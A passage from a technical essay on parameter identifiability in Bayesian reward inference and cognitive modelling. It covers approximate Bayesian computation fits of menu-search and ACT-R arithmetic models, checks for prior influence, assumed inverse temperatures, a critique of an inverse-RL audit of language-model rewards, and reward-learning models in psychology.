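Kangasrääsiö and Kaski then applied ABC to the behaviour of real people looking for an item in a drop-down menu. In their model, a user looks at one item at a time in a menu of eight. Each look reveals how closely the item is related to the target, and sometimes reveals something about its neighbours. The user loses one unit of reward per millisecond, gains 10,000 for finding the target or correctly deciding that it is absent, and loses 10,000 for giving up when it is present. A learning program finds the best way to search under these rules.

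The model has three unknown parameters: the duration of each fixation (a pause of the eyes on an item), the extra delay in selecting the target, and the probability of recalling the whole menu after the first look. The first two can count as reward parameters because they determine the time penalty for each action. The data are the times users took with the target present and with it absent. Both the data and the penalties are in milliseconds, so the scale is known, but the parameters are hard to identify because different combinations of the three can produce similar times.

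The MAP estimate was a fixation duration of 260 ms, a selection delay of 50 ms and a recall probability of 0.80. The posterior had two clear correlations:

- Fixation duration rises with recall probability. Longer fixations make a search slower, but a user who recalls the menu more often needs fewer of them.
- Fixation duration falls as selection delay rises, because both add to the time when the target is present.

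Kangasrääsiö and Kaski found no significant correlation between recall and selection delay, and concluded that a longer delay cannot fully compensate for better recall. This may be because the delay has no effect when the target is absent from the menu, since there is nothing to select. The times for those menus can therefore determine recall whatever the delay is.

However, their plots are slices through the posterior, each holding the third parameter at its MAP value. The plots therefore show only that recall and selection delay are uncorrelated at a fixed fixation duration. Suppose the posterior were normal and fixation duration had a correlation of 0.6 with recall and −0.6 with selection delay. If recall and delay were uncorrelated in the slice, their overall correlation would be −0.36, because both would vary with fixation duration. Slices can also make each parameter look more certain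 than it is, for the same reason that the mean-field fit did in the previous section.

The posterior remained wide for selection delay and recall. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski attribute the width for selection delay to the difficulty of pointing precisely with a mouse, and the width for recall to users learning the menus during the experiment. Both explanations concern variation between searches, which differs from uncertainty about an average. With enough searches, an observer could know the average delay precisely even if individual delays varied a lot. If recall improved during the experiment, the model is wrong to use a single recall probability, and a wide posterior for that probability does not describe the improvement. Such variation may still have widened the posterior indirectly. A model that cannot fit the data well has a high minimum discrepancy, so changing its parameters has less effect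 on the log discrepancy.

The table compares the model's predictions at the MAP estimate with the data. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Quantity | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Time, target absent | 430 ms (400) | 470 ms (240) |
| Time, target present | 980 ms (860) | 970 ms (350) |
| Eye movements, target absent | 1.4 (1.3) | 1.9 (1.0) |
| Eye movements, target present | 3.1 (2.8) | 2.2 (0.9) |

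The predicted average times closely match the observed ones, but the model was fitted to match them. The fitting procedure gave less weight to the spread of the times, and with the target present the predicted spread is almost two and a half times too large. The number of eye movements is a fairer test because the procedure did not use it. The model predicts about 40 per cent too many eye movements when the target is present and about a quarter too few when it is absent. The posterior describes uncertainty about the parameters assuming the model is right, so it doesn't account for these errors.

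### Two other fits to the same experiment

The workshop paper says that MAP estimates alone would not have revealed these trade-offs. *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues, 2017), from the same year, fitted several versions of the menu model to the same experiment but reported only MAP values, although ABC also gives a posterior.

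In the menu-search study, the researchers first treated only fixation duration as unknown. Earlier work had set it to 400 ms from the literature, but matching the overall average time gave 244 ms. The model then predicted an average of 0.93 seconds, against 0.92 in the data, but its times for menus without the target were four to six times too long. The researchers therefore changed the discrepancy to compare times for menus with and without the target separately, while still fitting one set of parameters to both. They also added a selection delay, then recall, then peripheral vision, which lets the user notice neighbouring items.

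Two years later, Kangasrääsiö, Jokinen and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation*, fitted a slightly simpler version of the model to about half of the users, using grid search, ABC, Nelder–Mead and Bayesian optimisation. The first two work as described earlier. Nelder–Mead is a local search that improves the fit step by step. Bayesian optimisation, used alone, reports the parameters with the best predicted fit and places no prior on them. The table lists the estimates from the three studies.

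| Fit | Fixation duration | Selection delay | Recall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, basic model | 210 ms | – | – |
| 2017, with selection delay | 170 ms | 320 ms | – |
| 2017, with recall as well | 290 ms | 300 ms | 0.87 |
| 2017, with peripheral vision as well | 280 ms | 290 ms | 0.69 |
| 2018, MAP estimate | 260 ms | 50 ms | 0.80 |
| 2019, grid search | 260 ms | 150 ms | 0.61 |
| 2019, Nelder–Mead | 220 ms | 290 ms | 0.51 |
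| 2019, Bayesian optimisation | 150 ms | 430 ms | 0.22 |
| 2019, ABC posterior mean | 220 ms | 290 ms | 0.58 |

The 2017 estimates move in the directions the 2018 posterior would suggest. Adding a selection delay shortened the estimated fixation duration from 210 to 170 ms. Adding recall lengthened it to 290 ms, because the model then needed only 1.8 fixations, instead of about 6, to decide that a target was absent. Someone who read only the second row would have no reason to doubt the 170 ms estimate.

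The last two rows differ along the same trade-offs. Bayesian optimisation alone estimated short fixations, a long selection delay and poor recall. With ABC, the estimated fixations were 70 ms longer, the delay was 140 ms shorter and recall was 0.36 higher. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues attribute the difference to the prior, which was centred on 300 ms for fixation duration, and note that 150 ms is low compared with the 225 to 400 ms reported in the literature. Using that knowledge is sensible, but the ABC figures are also posterior means, while the others are best-fitting points, so the prior may not account for all of the change.

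Computing limits also affected the results. Each method had about 700 hours of processor time, and Kangasrääsiö and colleagues say that none had properly converged. Nelder–Mead also treated each noisy simulation result as exact, so it settled on parameters that had fit well by luck, and after a while its error on the other half of the users began to rise. The differences between the four 2019 rows therefore reflect both trade-offs in the data and unfinished computation, and a longer run would remove only the effect of the unfinished computation.

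In both the 2018 and 2019 studies, the prior for recall had a mean of 0.69, the MAP value that the 2017 study had obtained from the same experiment. The same users' times therefore influenced the posterior twice, through the prior and through the likelihood. This makes the posterior somewhat narrower than the evidence justifies, and makes its agreement with the 2017 value less informative.

Kangasrääsiö and colleagues also computed separate posteriors for seven users. Three resembled the posterior for the whole group. Two users had short selection delays and slightly longer fixations, and one had a very long delay and very short fixations. These differences may be real, but they also lie along the trade-off between fixation duration and delay, where the times are least informative. If two users' posteriors overlap along that trade-off, their best-fitting values can look different even though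 the same parameters could explain both.

### A model of learning arithmetic

The 2019 study's other example has no reward to infer, but it shows how to discover a flat direction with little computation. The model uses ACT-R, a long-established program for simulating thought, to describe people practising a new kind of arithmetic problem. They calculate the answers at first, later retrieve them from memory, and finally respond automatically. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues fitted four parameters to the average time people spent on each stage, using about six hours of processor time per method. The parameters were the retrieval threshold, which is how active a memory must be to be recalled; the latency factor, which scales recall time; the base level of a memory's activation; and the amount of random noise in that activation.

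| Method | Retrieval threshold | Latency factor | Base-level activation | Activation noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | −3.0 | 0.07 | 14.3 | 0.06 |
| Nelder–Mead | −2.9 | 0.07 | 16.9 | 0.03 |
| Bayesian optimisation | −2.9 | 0.07 | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| ABC posterior mean | −2.9 | 0.07 | 12.2 | 0.08 |

The four methods agree on the first two parameters, but their estimates of base-level activation cover half of its permitted range of 0 to 20, and their estimates of noise cover about half of its range. The fitted surfaces show that the model's predictions hardly change with either of these parameters, which explains the spread. A study that used only Nelder–Mead would have reported an activation of 16.9 and a threshold of −2.9 with nothing to show that the data supported only the threshold.

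Running several optimisers can thus reveal a flat direction without a posterior, if they disagree. Their agreement is weaker evidence that there is no flat direction, because methods that start from similar places or share the same bounds may stop at the same point on a ridge. Disagreement also doesn't show why the direction is flat. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues point out that a flat posterior can mean either that a parameter has no effect on the predictions or that there are too few data to determine it.

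A posterior can favour some parameter values even when the likelihood is flat. For activation noise, different values fitted the data about equally well, but the posterior favoured larger ones because of the prior. The prior was centred at 0.3, well above the study's upper limit of 0.15, so it rose across the whole permitted range.

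## Checking whether the data or the prior fixed a parameter

The flat likelihood for the activation noise in the arithmetic model showed that the prior had influenced the posterior. Someone who has only the posterior needs another way to separate the influence of the data from that of the prior, and can use a general result about Bayesian updating to find one.

### What data can and cannot update

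Split the parameters into a part $\phi$, which determines the probability of the data, and a remainder $\lambda$, which does not appear in the likelihood once $\phi$ is given. For the traveller, $\phi$ consists of the products $\beta w_t$ and $\beta w_c$, and $\lambda$ can be $\beta$. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$p(\phi,\lambda \mid \mathcal{D}) = p(\phi \mid \mathcal{D})\; p(\lambda \mid \phi).$$

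The data change only the first factor; the second stays the same as in the prior. *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Gustafson, 2011) shows that, as the record grows without limit, $\phi$ settles at its true value and the distribution of $\lambda$ becomes its prior conditional on that value. The posterior for the traveller's $\log\beta$ could therefore be narrower than the prior even though her choices gave no direct information about the scale.

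A proper prior, one whose total probability is 1, always makes a Bayesian analysis possible. But there is "no Bayesian free lunch", in the words of Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*. The price is that some quantities have exactly the same distribution before and after the data. With independent standard normal priors on the logs of the traveller's three parameters, one such quantity is

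$$\kappa = \log\beta - \log w_t - \log w_c.$$

It is independent of both products, so its standard deviation is 1.73 before her first choice and 1.73 after her millionth.

Gustafson's *Concluding Thoughts* opens with a 1971 passage in which the statistician Dennis Lindley remarked that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulties in the Bayesian approach". He added that data don't change the distribution of the unidentified parameter given the others, but may change its marginal distribution a great deal if the prior ties it closely to them. The broadest definition in *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014) is similarly permissive, counting a Bayesian model as identified whenever its posterior is proper. By that standard, the traveller's inverse temperature is identified.

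Others think this gives too little weight to how people read a posterior. San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, review forty years of papers on the argument and conclude that all the learning in a Bayesian model is about the smallest set of quantities that describes how the data arise. For the traveller, that set is the two products. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, call the remaining factor, the distribution of $\lambda$ given $\phi$, an "unrevisable prior". To avoid choosing one, they consider a class of priors that have the same distribution for $\phi$ but differ in this factor. With no restriction on it, the traveller's $\beta$ could be any positive number.

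Lindley was right about the calculation. But when someone publishes "$\beta = 0.69$, 95 per cent interval 0.19 to 1.81", a reader can mistake the interval for a measurement. More data would normally correct a poor prior, but they cannot do so here.

A credible interval can leave out values that fit just as well as those inside it, as the traveller with $\beta = 2$ showed. Moon and Schorfheide contrast this with a frequentist confidence interval, which must cover the true value at the stated rate wherever in the permitted range that value lies. When the ends of that range are estimated, the confidence interval extends slightly beyond them.

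A prior that the data cannot revise can still be useful if it is a good one. In a 2011 report, Gustafson tested this on a clinical trial in which some patients ignore their assigned treatment, so that even unlimited data give only a range for the treatment's average effect. Across 10,000 sets of parameters drawn from the prior, the distribution that used the prior within that range typically gave the true effect a density 12 per cent higher than a flat distribution did. Most of this gain depends on drawing the true parameters from the same prior that the analyst uses, which an observer who guesses at a prior for $\beta$ cannot guarantee.

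### Five checks

The most direct check is to change the prior and fit again. When the observer moved the prior mean of the traveller's $\log\beta$ from 0 to 2, the estimate moved by only $2/3$ because the priors on the two weights, not the data, held it back. With eight weights it would have moved by only $2/9$. The observer can check this by moving all the priors along the ridge together, raising the mean of $\log\beta$ by 1 and lowering the mean of each log weight by 1. The estimate of $\log\beta$ then rises by exactly 1, and the predicted choices stay the same.

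The prior on one parameter can look like evidence about another. In evolutionary biology, Cornuault (2022), *Bayesian Analyses of Comparative Data with the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Model*, studied a model in which natural selection pulls a trait, such as body size, from an ancestral value towards an optimum. Data from living species determine only a weighted average of the two values, so the likelihood has an exactly flat ridge. In one example, selection had been weak and both values had a prior standard deviation of 5. If the data fixed the average exactly, the posterior standard deviation would be about 1.3 for the ancestral value and 4.8 for the optimum. The ancestral value looks well measured, but its interval would widen if the biologist put a wider prior on the optimum. A second ridge, between the strength of selection and the rate of random change, is nearly flat. With a narrower prior on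 the rate of random change, the 95 per cent interval for the strength of selection no longer contained the true value.

Comparing prior and posterior along combinations of parameters avoids this confusion. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw samples from the prior and the posterior.
2. Rescale the parameters so that the prior has variance 1 in every direction.
3. Find the eigenvectors of the posterior covariance matrix, which are the directions along which the posterior varies independently.
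4. Read each eigenvalue as the share of the prior variance that remains in that direction.

With unlimited data, the traveller's three shares are 0, 0 and 1, and the share of 1 belongs to $\kappa$. Examining each parameter separately would give a share of one third for each. The method covers only linear combinations of parameters, so it can miss a curved ridge. A share near 1 also doesn't show whether more data would help.

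Bounds complicate the comparison because data about $\phi$ can narrow the range of values that $\lambda$ can take, which Gustafson calls "indirect learning". In the grid world, where both weights had to lie between −1 and 0, learning that the second weight was twice the first would rule out any first weight below −0.5. This narrower range is informative only if the observer has good reason to believe the bounds.

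The third check, profile likelihood, uses no prior. *A practical guide for the generation of model-based virtual clinical trials* describes fixing one parameter at a chosen value, finding the best fit over all the others, repeating this across a range of values, and plotting the results. If the observer fixes the traveller's $\beta$ at 0.1, 1 and then 10, the weights adjust each time and the best fit stays equally good, so the profile is flat. *Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework* notes that the observer can also profile any combination of parameters this way. The profile of the ratio has a clear peak, and it gave the interval of 3.6 to 5.9 minutes per pound reported earlier.

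A flat profile indicates structural non-identifiability and a shallow one indicates weak identification, but *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* points out that where to draw the line between shallow and steep is a matter of choice. *An in-silico analysis of experimental designs to study ventricular function* treats profiles that are flat on only one side as cases that more data could resolve. That is often true, but not for the perfectly consistent traveller. Her profile for $\beta w_t$ levels off as $\beta w_t$ goes to infinity, and observing more of her choices raises the lower limit but never gives an upper one.

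The procedure needs to optimise over the other parameters rather than average over them. Florens and Simoni (2021) show in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* that averaging can make data informative about a parameter that the original likelihood leaves unidentified. If the observer averages the traveller's likelihood over standard normal priors on her log weights, the resulting curve for $\beta$ peaks at 0.45. This peak comes from combining the two products, which the data determine, with the priors on the weights.

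The fourth check examines the Hessian of the negative log-likelihood at its minimum. For the traveller's 200 choices, with the logs of $\beta$, $w_t$ and $w_c$ as parameters, the Hessian's eigenvalues are about 295, 20 and 0. The largest belongs to a direction close to the log ratio. The zero belongs to $(1,-1,-1)$, the exact direction of the ridge, which raises $\beta$ and lowers both weights by the same factor. Computers rarely return an exact zero, so a zero eigenvalue may be indistinguishable from a tiny one. Collecting more choices of the same kinds helps, because only a nonzero eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of choices.

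Finally, the observer can choose some parameters, simulate data from them, fit the model and see whether the fit recovers them. Psychologists often use this test, but a careless version is very misleading. Suppose the observer draws thousands of travellers from the prior and simulates unlimited choices for each. The correlation between the true values of $\log\beta$ and the posterior means is 0.82, even though the choices contain no information about the scale. This happens because travellers with large products tend to have a large $\beta$, and the prior divides every product in the same way. To catch the failure, the observer should simulate travellers with identical products but different values of $\beta$, say 0.5 and 2. These travellers lie on the same ridge, so their estimates will be the same.

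The table shows the results of three of these checks with unlimited data and independent standard normal priors on the logs. Adding weights improves every result for $\log\beta$, even though the scale remains unidentified. "Unlearned combination" means $\kappa$, or its equivalent when there are eight weights.

| Check | $\log\beta$, two weights | $\log\beta$, eight weights | Unlearned combination |
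|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior standard deviation as a share of the prior's | 58% | 33% | 100% |
| Change in the estimate when its own prior mean rises by 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Correlation of true and recovered values | 0.82 | 0.94 | None, as the estimate never varies |

### Doing without a posterior

Finding a straight ridge often doesn't require a posterior, because profile likelihoods, Hessians and recovery tests all work with maximum likelihood. In *Causal contribution and dynamical encoding in the striatum during evidence accumulation*, Yartsev, Hanks and colleagues (2018) fitted a model to the choices of rats that listened to clicks from both sides and chose the side with more. The model has one noise parameter for hearing each click and another for keeping the running count. When they silenced part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, in both hemispheres, a weighted sum of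 the two noises rose from 32 to 117, and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

The fit could not show which noise had risen. Taken at face value, the weights of 0.92 and 0.39 mean that a sum of 117 could come from counting noise of 127 and no hearing noise, or from hearing noise of 300 and no counting noise. Yartsev and colleagues saw the trade-off as a ridge in the likelihood and reported the sum, with no prior. (They did scale the plotted likelihood so that it could show percentages of probability mass, which produces the same picture as a posterior with a flat prior.)

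Curvature at the peak is less reliable when the ridge bends. For the traveller at $\beta = 1$, $w_t = 0.2$ and $w_c = 1$, the Hessian in the parameters themselves, rather than their logs, correctly gives the direction of the ridge at that point, but the ridge then curves away from this straight line. If the observer follows the line to $\beta = 1.9$, the weights fall to 0.02 and 0.1, and the model predicts that the traveller takes the £1 offer 55 per cent of the time instead of 73.

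Curvature at one peak also doesn't show whether there are others. *How to think about "identifiability" in Bayesian inference?* gives the example of models that place people and test questions on a common scale. If the model doesn't fix which end of the scale is which, reversing the scale gives a mirror-image peak that fits just as well, and each peak can be steep on every side. The posterior contains both peaks, but a random walk that starts near one may never reach the other, so computing a posterior doesn't guarantee finding both.

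A third failure occurs when an estimate lies at a bound. In sessions where Yartsev and colleagues silenced only one side of the brain, the estimated rate of random errors away from that side was 0.00, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14. A symmetrical interval around zero would have included impossible negative error rates. The likelihood may also still be sloping at a bound, so its curvature there gives little information about the uncertainty.

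Profile likelihood handles curved ridges and parameter bounds better than curvature does. *Driving the Model to Its Limit* explains that the profile follows the best path through the parameter space, whereas curvature describes only the area around the peak. Profile likelihood can also show a flat ridge more clearly than a posterior can, because a proper prior gives the posterior a peak along the ridge. However, each point on the profile needs a new optimisation, which for the commuter means solving many planning problems, and a search that gets stuck distorts the curve.

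Algebra is a better check than fitting a model when the ambiguity is exact, as it is for the reward's scale and for potential shaping. Fitting adds nothing to the earlier proofs of these ambiguities. However, the proofs can't show whether a parameter is weakly identified, because that depends on the particular behaviour log.

### What an assumed inverse temperature does

Many studies avoid the scale problem by assuming a value, $\hat\beta$, for the inverse temperature. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when that value is wrong.

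Suppose a traveller loses 1 unit of reward per minute, and an observer thinks a pound could be worth 1, 5 or 12 minutes to her. The true value is 5 minutes, and the prior gives each value a probability of one third. The traveller gets one offer, to save 10 minutes for £1. The table gives the posterior if she accepts, as she should, and if she refuses by mistake.

| Minutes per pound | Accepts, $\hat\beta = 0.1$ | Accepts, $\hat\beta = 1$ | Refuses, $\hat\beta = 0.1$ | Refuses, $\hat\beta = 1$ |
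|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 47.3% | 24% | 0.01% |
| 5 (true) | 35% | 47.0% | 31% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 25% | 5.6% | 45% | 99.2% |

When she accepts, the best-fitting value is 1 minute per pound under either assumed $\hat\beta$, so a point estimate would not change. The posterior does change, because with the higher $\hat\beta$ the same single choice almost rules out 12 minutes. When she refuses, the higher $\hat\beta$ makes the observer nearly certain of a false value.

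Ghosal and colleagues prove general versions of the last two effects. As $\hat\beta$ grows, the posterior concentrates on fewer rewards, and after a mistaken choice the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially. They also state that if a person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for every $\hat\beta$, but this is too strong. The proof omits the denominator of the softmax formula, which varies with the reward, and in the table a cost of 1 minute fits her correct choice better than the true cost of 5. Still, the best-fitting reward can stay the same while the posterior around it narrows.

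In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, a person guided a robot through coloured grid worlds by demonstrating routes, comparing them or stopping the robot. The robot considered 1,000 possible rewards. One version of the robot assumed $\hat\beta = 1$. Another first estimated $\hat\beta$ from the person's responses to four known rewards, five for each, and then inferred the unknown reward from five new responses. When the feedback was very noisy, the second version did much better than the first and about as well as a robot that knew the true value. Setting $\hat\beta$ too high did more harm than setting it too low, and they advise erring on the low side. Their main score was the loss from following the best policy for the average inferred reward. Doubling a reward does not change its best policy, so this score would not reveal an error of scale.

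If the weights can take any size, changing the assumed $\hat\beta$ only rescales the estimate and its standard error. With the traveller's 200 choices, assuming $\hat\beta = 1$ gives an estimate for $w_c$ of 0.995 with a standard error of 0.30. Assuming $\hat\beta = 10$ gives an estimate of 0.0995 with a standard error of 0.030, so the interval is ten times narrower but contains no more information.

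### A narrow posterior around the wrong reward

All five checks assume that the behavioural model is right. The observer who left out the traveller's taste for a smoother ride got a ratio of 5 minutes per pound, when the true figure was 6.7. With 10,000 choices of each kind, the 95 per cent interval would run from 4.9 to 5.1. Changing the prior would hardly move it, the profile would be steep, and the Hessian would show no flat direction for the ratio. The recovery test would also succeed, because the simulated choices would leave out the taste for a smoother ride too.

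Skalse and Abate argue that some error of this kind is unavoidable, since a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would require answering many of the main questions of psychology. They cite observable differences between human data and data simulated from the standard assumptions. It matters whether a slightly wrong model gives a slightly wrong reward or a very wrong one, and the evidence they review is mixed. Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrink as the model improves. Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that being wrong about which options a person had can be catastrophic. In the commuter's case, an observer who didn't know the river road was closed all week might conclude that she disliked the view.

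Ghosal and colleagues are more optimistic about estimating $\hat\beta$, which they found improved the inferred rewards even when people's errors were systematic rather than random. A lower $\hat\beta$ treats some of the misfit as noise and widens the posterior. Estimating $\hat\beta$ would not correct the traveller's ratio, however, because the model without comfort already fits her two frequencies perfectly.

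The observer needs data that could contradict the model to find a mistake in it. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) builds a test of the model into the inference. It puts a prior on the choice probabilities, which the data do identify, and then finds the set of parameters that could produce each posterior draw of those probabilities. If the set is often empty, the model is probably wrong.

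For example, an observer might drop softmax and assume only that the traveller takes the better route more than half the time. Suppose she takes the fast route 60 per cent of the time when saving 10 minutes costs £2, but only 40 per cent when it costs £1. The first figure requires a ratio below 5 minutes per pound and the second a ratio above 10, so no ratio fits both. With a short record, these percentages could be due to chance, so the share of draws that give an empty set of ratios measures how seriously to take the conflict. The test cannot detect a wrong model that fits all the data, as the model without comfort did until the observer made a third offer.

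### *The Alignment Auditor*

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, applied Bayesian IRL to language models. They trained a copy of a model to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then gave the original and the copy the same prompts and treated each of the copy's completions as preferred to the original's. From these pairs they tried to infer the reward the copy had learned. Because they knew the true reward, they could check the result.

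The inferred reward is $\theta^\top\phi(o)$, a weighted sum of features $\phi(o)$ that the language model computes for a text $o$. The probability of a preference is a softmax over the rewards of the two completions, with a fixed inverse temperature $\alpha$. Bou and colleagues gave the weights a normal prior with mean zero and used a mean-field approximation to the posterior. They divided the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

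They measured ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix. In a mean-field approximation this is the sum of the logarithms of the variances, so it falls as the posterior narrows. It fell in every round, which they present as direct evidence that non-identifiability was shrinking. They also compared the five-round procedure with a single round on the language model Llama-3.2-1B:

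| Measure | Single round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Correct predictions of the preferred completion | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Score for separating toxic from non-toxic texts (0.5 is chance) | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Uncertainty about single texts due to the reward | 0.127 | 0.068 |

The log-determinant is a poor measure of what remains unidentified, because it sums the log variances of all the directions. Suppose there are two directions, each with a prior variance of 1, so the log-determinant starts at zero. The data reduce the first variance to 0.01 and leave the second at 1. The log-determinant is now $\log(0.01 \times 1) = -4.6$, the same as if both variances had fallen to 0.1. More data about the first direction would lower it further, even though nothing had been learned about the second.

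The mean-field approximation makes the problem worse. On the ridge used earlier to test it, the true log-determinant is again −4.6, but the mean-field fit gives −7.8, and would still do so if the ridge were infinitely long. Such ridges are likely because features computed by a language model are often correlated. If two features were identical, the data could determine only the sum of their weights, yet both reported variances would shrink with every round.

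In fact the variances have to shrink. Setting the derivative of the fitting objective to zero gives, for weight $i$ after a new round,

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{i,\text{new}}^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{i,\text{old}}^2} + \alpha^2 \sum_n \mathbb{E}\left[p_n(1-p_n)\right] (\Delta\phi_{n,i})^2,$$

where $p_n$ is the predicted probability of the preference in pair $n$ and $\Delta\phi_{n,i}$ is the difference between the two texts in feature $i$. Nothing in the sum can be negative. Bou and colleagues say that an expanding posterior would signal conflicting data, but if the optimiser does its job, the posterior cannot expand. Labelling the pairs by tossing a coin would also make it contract, and probably faster, because $p_n(1-p_n)$ is largest when the model cannot predict the preference.

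The comparison between one round and five is also hard to interpret. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in five parts. If the single round used all the pairs, the gap between −196 and −897 must come from the approximation or the optimiser, which ran for 3,000 steps per round, or 15,000 over five rounds. If it used only a fifth of the pairs, the gap partly reflects the amount of data.

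Bou and colleagues report a lower log-determinant for the larger Llama-3.1-8B, −1,285, and conclude that rewards become more identifiable as models grow. But the larger model represents a text with 4,096 numbers and the smaller one with 2,048. Dividing each log-determinant by the matching count and exponentiating gives a typical variance per weight of 0.73 for the larger model and 0.65 for the smaller, so if both started from the same prior, the larger model's weights are less certain. The larger model's reward predicted preferences slightly better, at 77.3 per cent. On a second task, with helpfulness as the true reward, the two models scored 72.9 and 72.5 per cent.

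The framework does better as a detector of unusual text. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance of the inferred reward separated the affected outputs from clean ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The average reward scored at most 0.71 and the toxicity classifier at most 0.58. The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data, which they take as evidence that the variance reflects ambiguity about the reward. But much of that correlation follows from the formula for the variance, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2\,\phi_i(o)^2$. The features are scaled to average zero, so texts far from the average get a high variance almost automatically.

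Their most useful evidence comes from training new models on the inferred reward. A model trained on the first-round reward learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true classifier. The later rewards were therefore good enough for this training, but a reward does not have to be unique to produce this behaviour. The training also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour, so the size of the reward mattered as well as its direction. That size depended on the $\alpha$ that Bou and colleagues had fixed in advance.

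To see what remains ambiguous, an auditor could fit a posterior that keeps the correlations, using fewer features if necessary, and report the largest share of prior variance left in any direction. In the two-direction example, that share is 1.

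## Cognitive models: learning, perception and movement

Psychologists fit models much like the commuter's to people's choices, then use the fitted parameters to describe the people themselves. Some may link low reward sensitivity to depression, while others may interpret a low inverse temperature as a taste for exploration. These conclusions require measuring each parameter separately, but in the most common model of learning from reward, choices alone cannot separate reward sensitivity from inverse temperature.

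### Reward sensitivity and inverse temperature

Suppose a person plays two slot machines many times and learns from the payouts. After each play, she updates the value $V$ of the machine she chose:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(\rho r - V).$$

Here $r$ is the payout, and the reward sensitivity $\rho$ is how much one unit of payout is worth to her. Each time, she moves the old value towards the payout's worth by a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between them, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and lies between 0 and 1. She chooses between the machines by softmax with inverse temperature $\beta$.

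If both values start at zero, her choices depend on $\rho$ and $\beta$ only through their product. To prove this, let $U$ be the value that the same payouts would produce in a learner with $\rho = 1$. At the start, $V = \rho U$, because both are zero. If $V = \rho U$ before a play, then afterwards

$$V + \alpha(\rho r - V) = \rho U + \alpha(\rho r - \rho U) = \rho\,[U + \alpha(r - U)],$$

which is $\rho$ times the new value of $U$. By induction, $V = \rho U$ after every play. Softmax uses only $\beta V = (\beta\rho)U$, so doubling $\rho$ and halving $\beta$ changes nothing. The learning rate is not part of this symmetry.

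Van Maanen and Miletić (2020) make the same point in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, but they call the identified quantity a ratio of the two parameters. Under their update rule it is the product, since doubling both parameters would make choices more consistent while leaving the ratio unchanged.

A known, nonzero starting value breaks the symmetry because it does not grow with $\rho$. But its contribution is multiplied by $1-\alpha$ with every play. With a learning rate of 0.3, less than 3 per cent of it remains after ten plays, so only the first few choices provide much information about the scale. If the researcher has to estimate the starting value too, the symmetry returns.

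In *Autistic traits relate to reduced reward sensitivity in learning from point-light displays*, Buehler, Potocar and colleagues (2025) estimated all three parameters. Sixty-three people learned to sort numbers into two groups, using feedback from moving dots that formed faces or symbols. People with more autistic traits learned about as well as the others, but their estimated reward sensitivity for wins was lower. Buehler and colleagues concluded that these people assigned rewarding feedback a lower internal value.

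If the values in the model started at zero, the choices alone could not support that conclusion. The fit allowed reward sensitivities between 0 and 1 and inverse temperatures between 1 and 50, so a product of 5 could mean a sensitivity of 1 with an inverse temperature of 5, or 0.1 with 50. A penalty on large parameters would then determine the point on the ridge, much as the prior did for the traveller. People with more autistic traits also had a higher inverse temperature after losses. Movement along the ridge would produce such opposite changes in the two parameters, but it would normally raise the inverse temperature after wins as well, and the paper reports an association only for losses.

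### Learning rate and inverse temperature

Most studies set $\rho$ to 1, which leaves a weaker trade-off between the learning rate and the inverse temperature. Starting from zero, the value of a machine after $n$ plays with payouts $r_1, \dots, r_n$ is

$$V_n = \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{n} (1-\alpha)^{n-k}\, r_k.$$

If $n\alpha$ is well below 1, the factors $(1-\alpha)^{n-k}$ are all close to 1, so the value is roughly $\alpha$ times the machine's total payout. The choices then depend almost entirely on the product $\alpha\beta$. The two parameters can be told apart only by how quickly old payouts lose their influence, and at a learning rate of 0.01, a payout from ten plays ago still counts 90 per cent as much as the latest one.

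For example, suppose one learner has $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 10$, and another has $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\beta = 5$. After ten payouts of 1 from the same machine, $\beta V$ is 0.96 for the first learner and 0.91 for the second. After a hundred, it is 6.3 and 4.3, a large difference. But given a choice between this machine and one worth zero, they would by then pick this one 99.8 and 98.7 per cent of the time, so it would take hundreds more choices to tell them apart.

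The trade-off is therefore a problem in tasks where the correct response is always rewarded. Kurtenbach, Ort and colleagues (2022), in *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, used such a task, in which 60 volunteers learned when to press a button and when to hold back. They fixed the learning rate at 0.06 because it correlates strongly with the softmax temperature when feedback is deterministic. They then tested whether people follow what they have learned more closely while feedback is switched off. The temperature did not clearly change, but the general tendency to press was weaker, and the result was the same over a wide range of fixed learning rates. Comparing temperatures with and without feedback is safer than relying on a single estimate, because a wrong learning rate distorts both temperatures in similar ways.

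### When the inverse temperature has no upper limit

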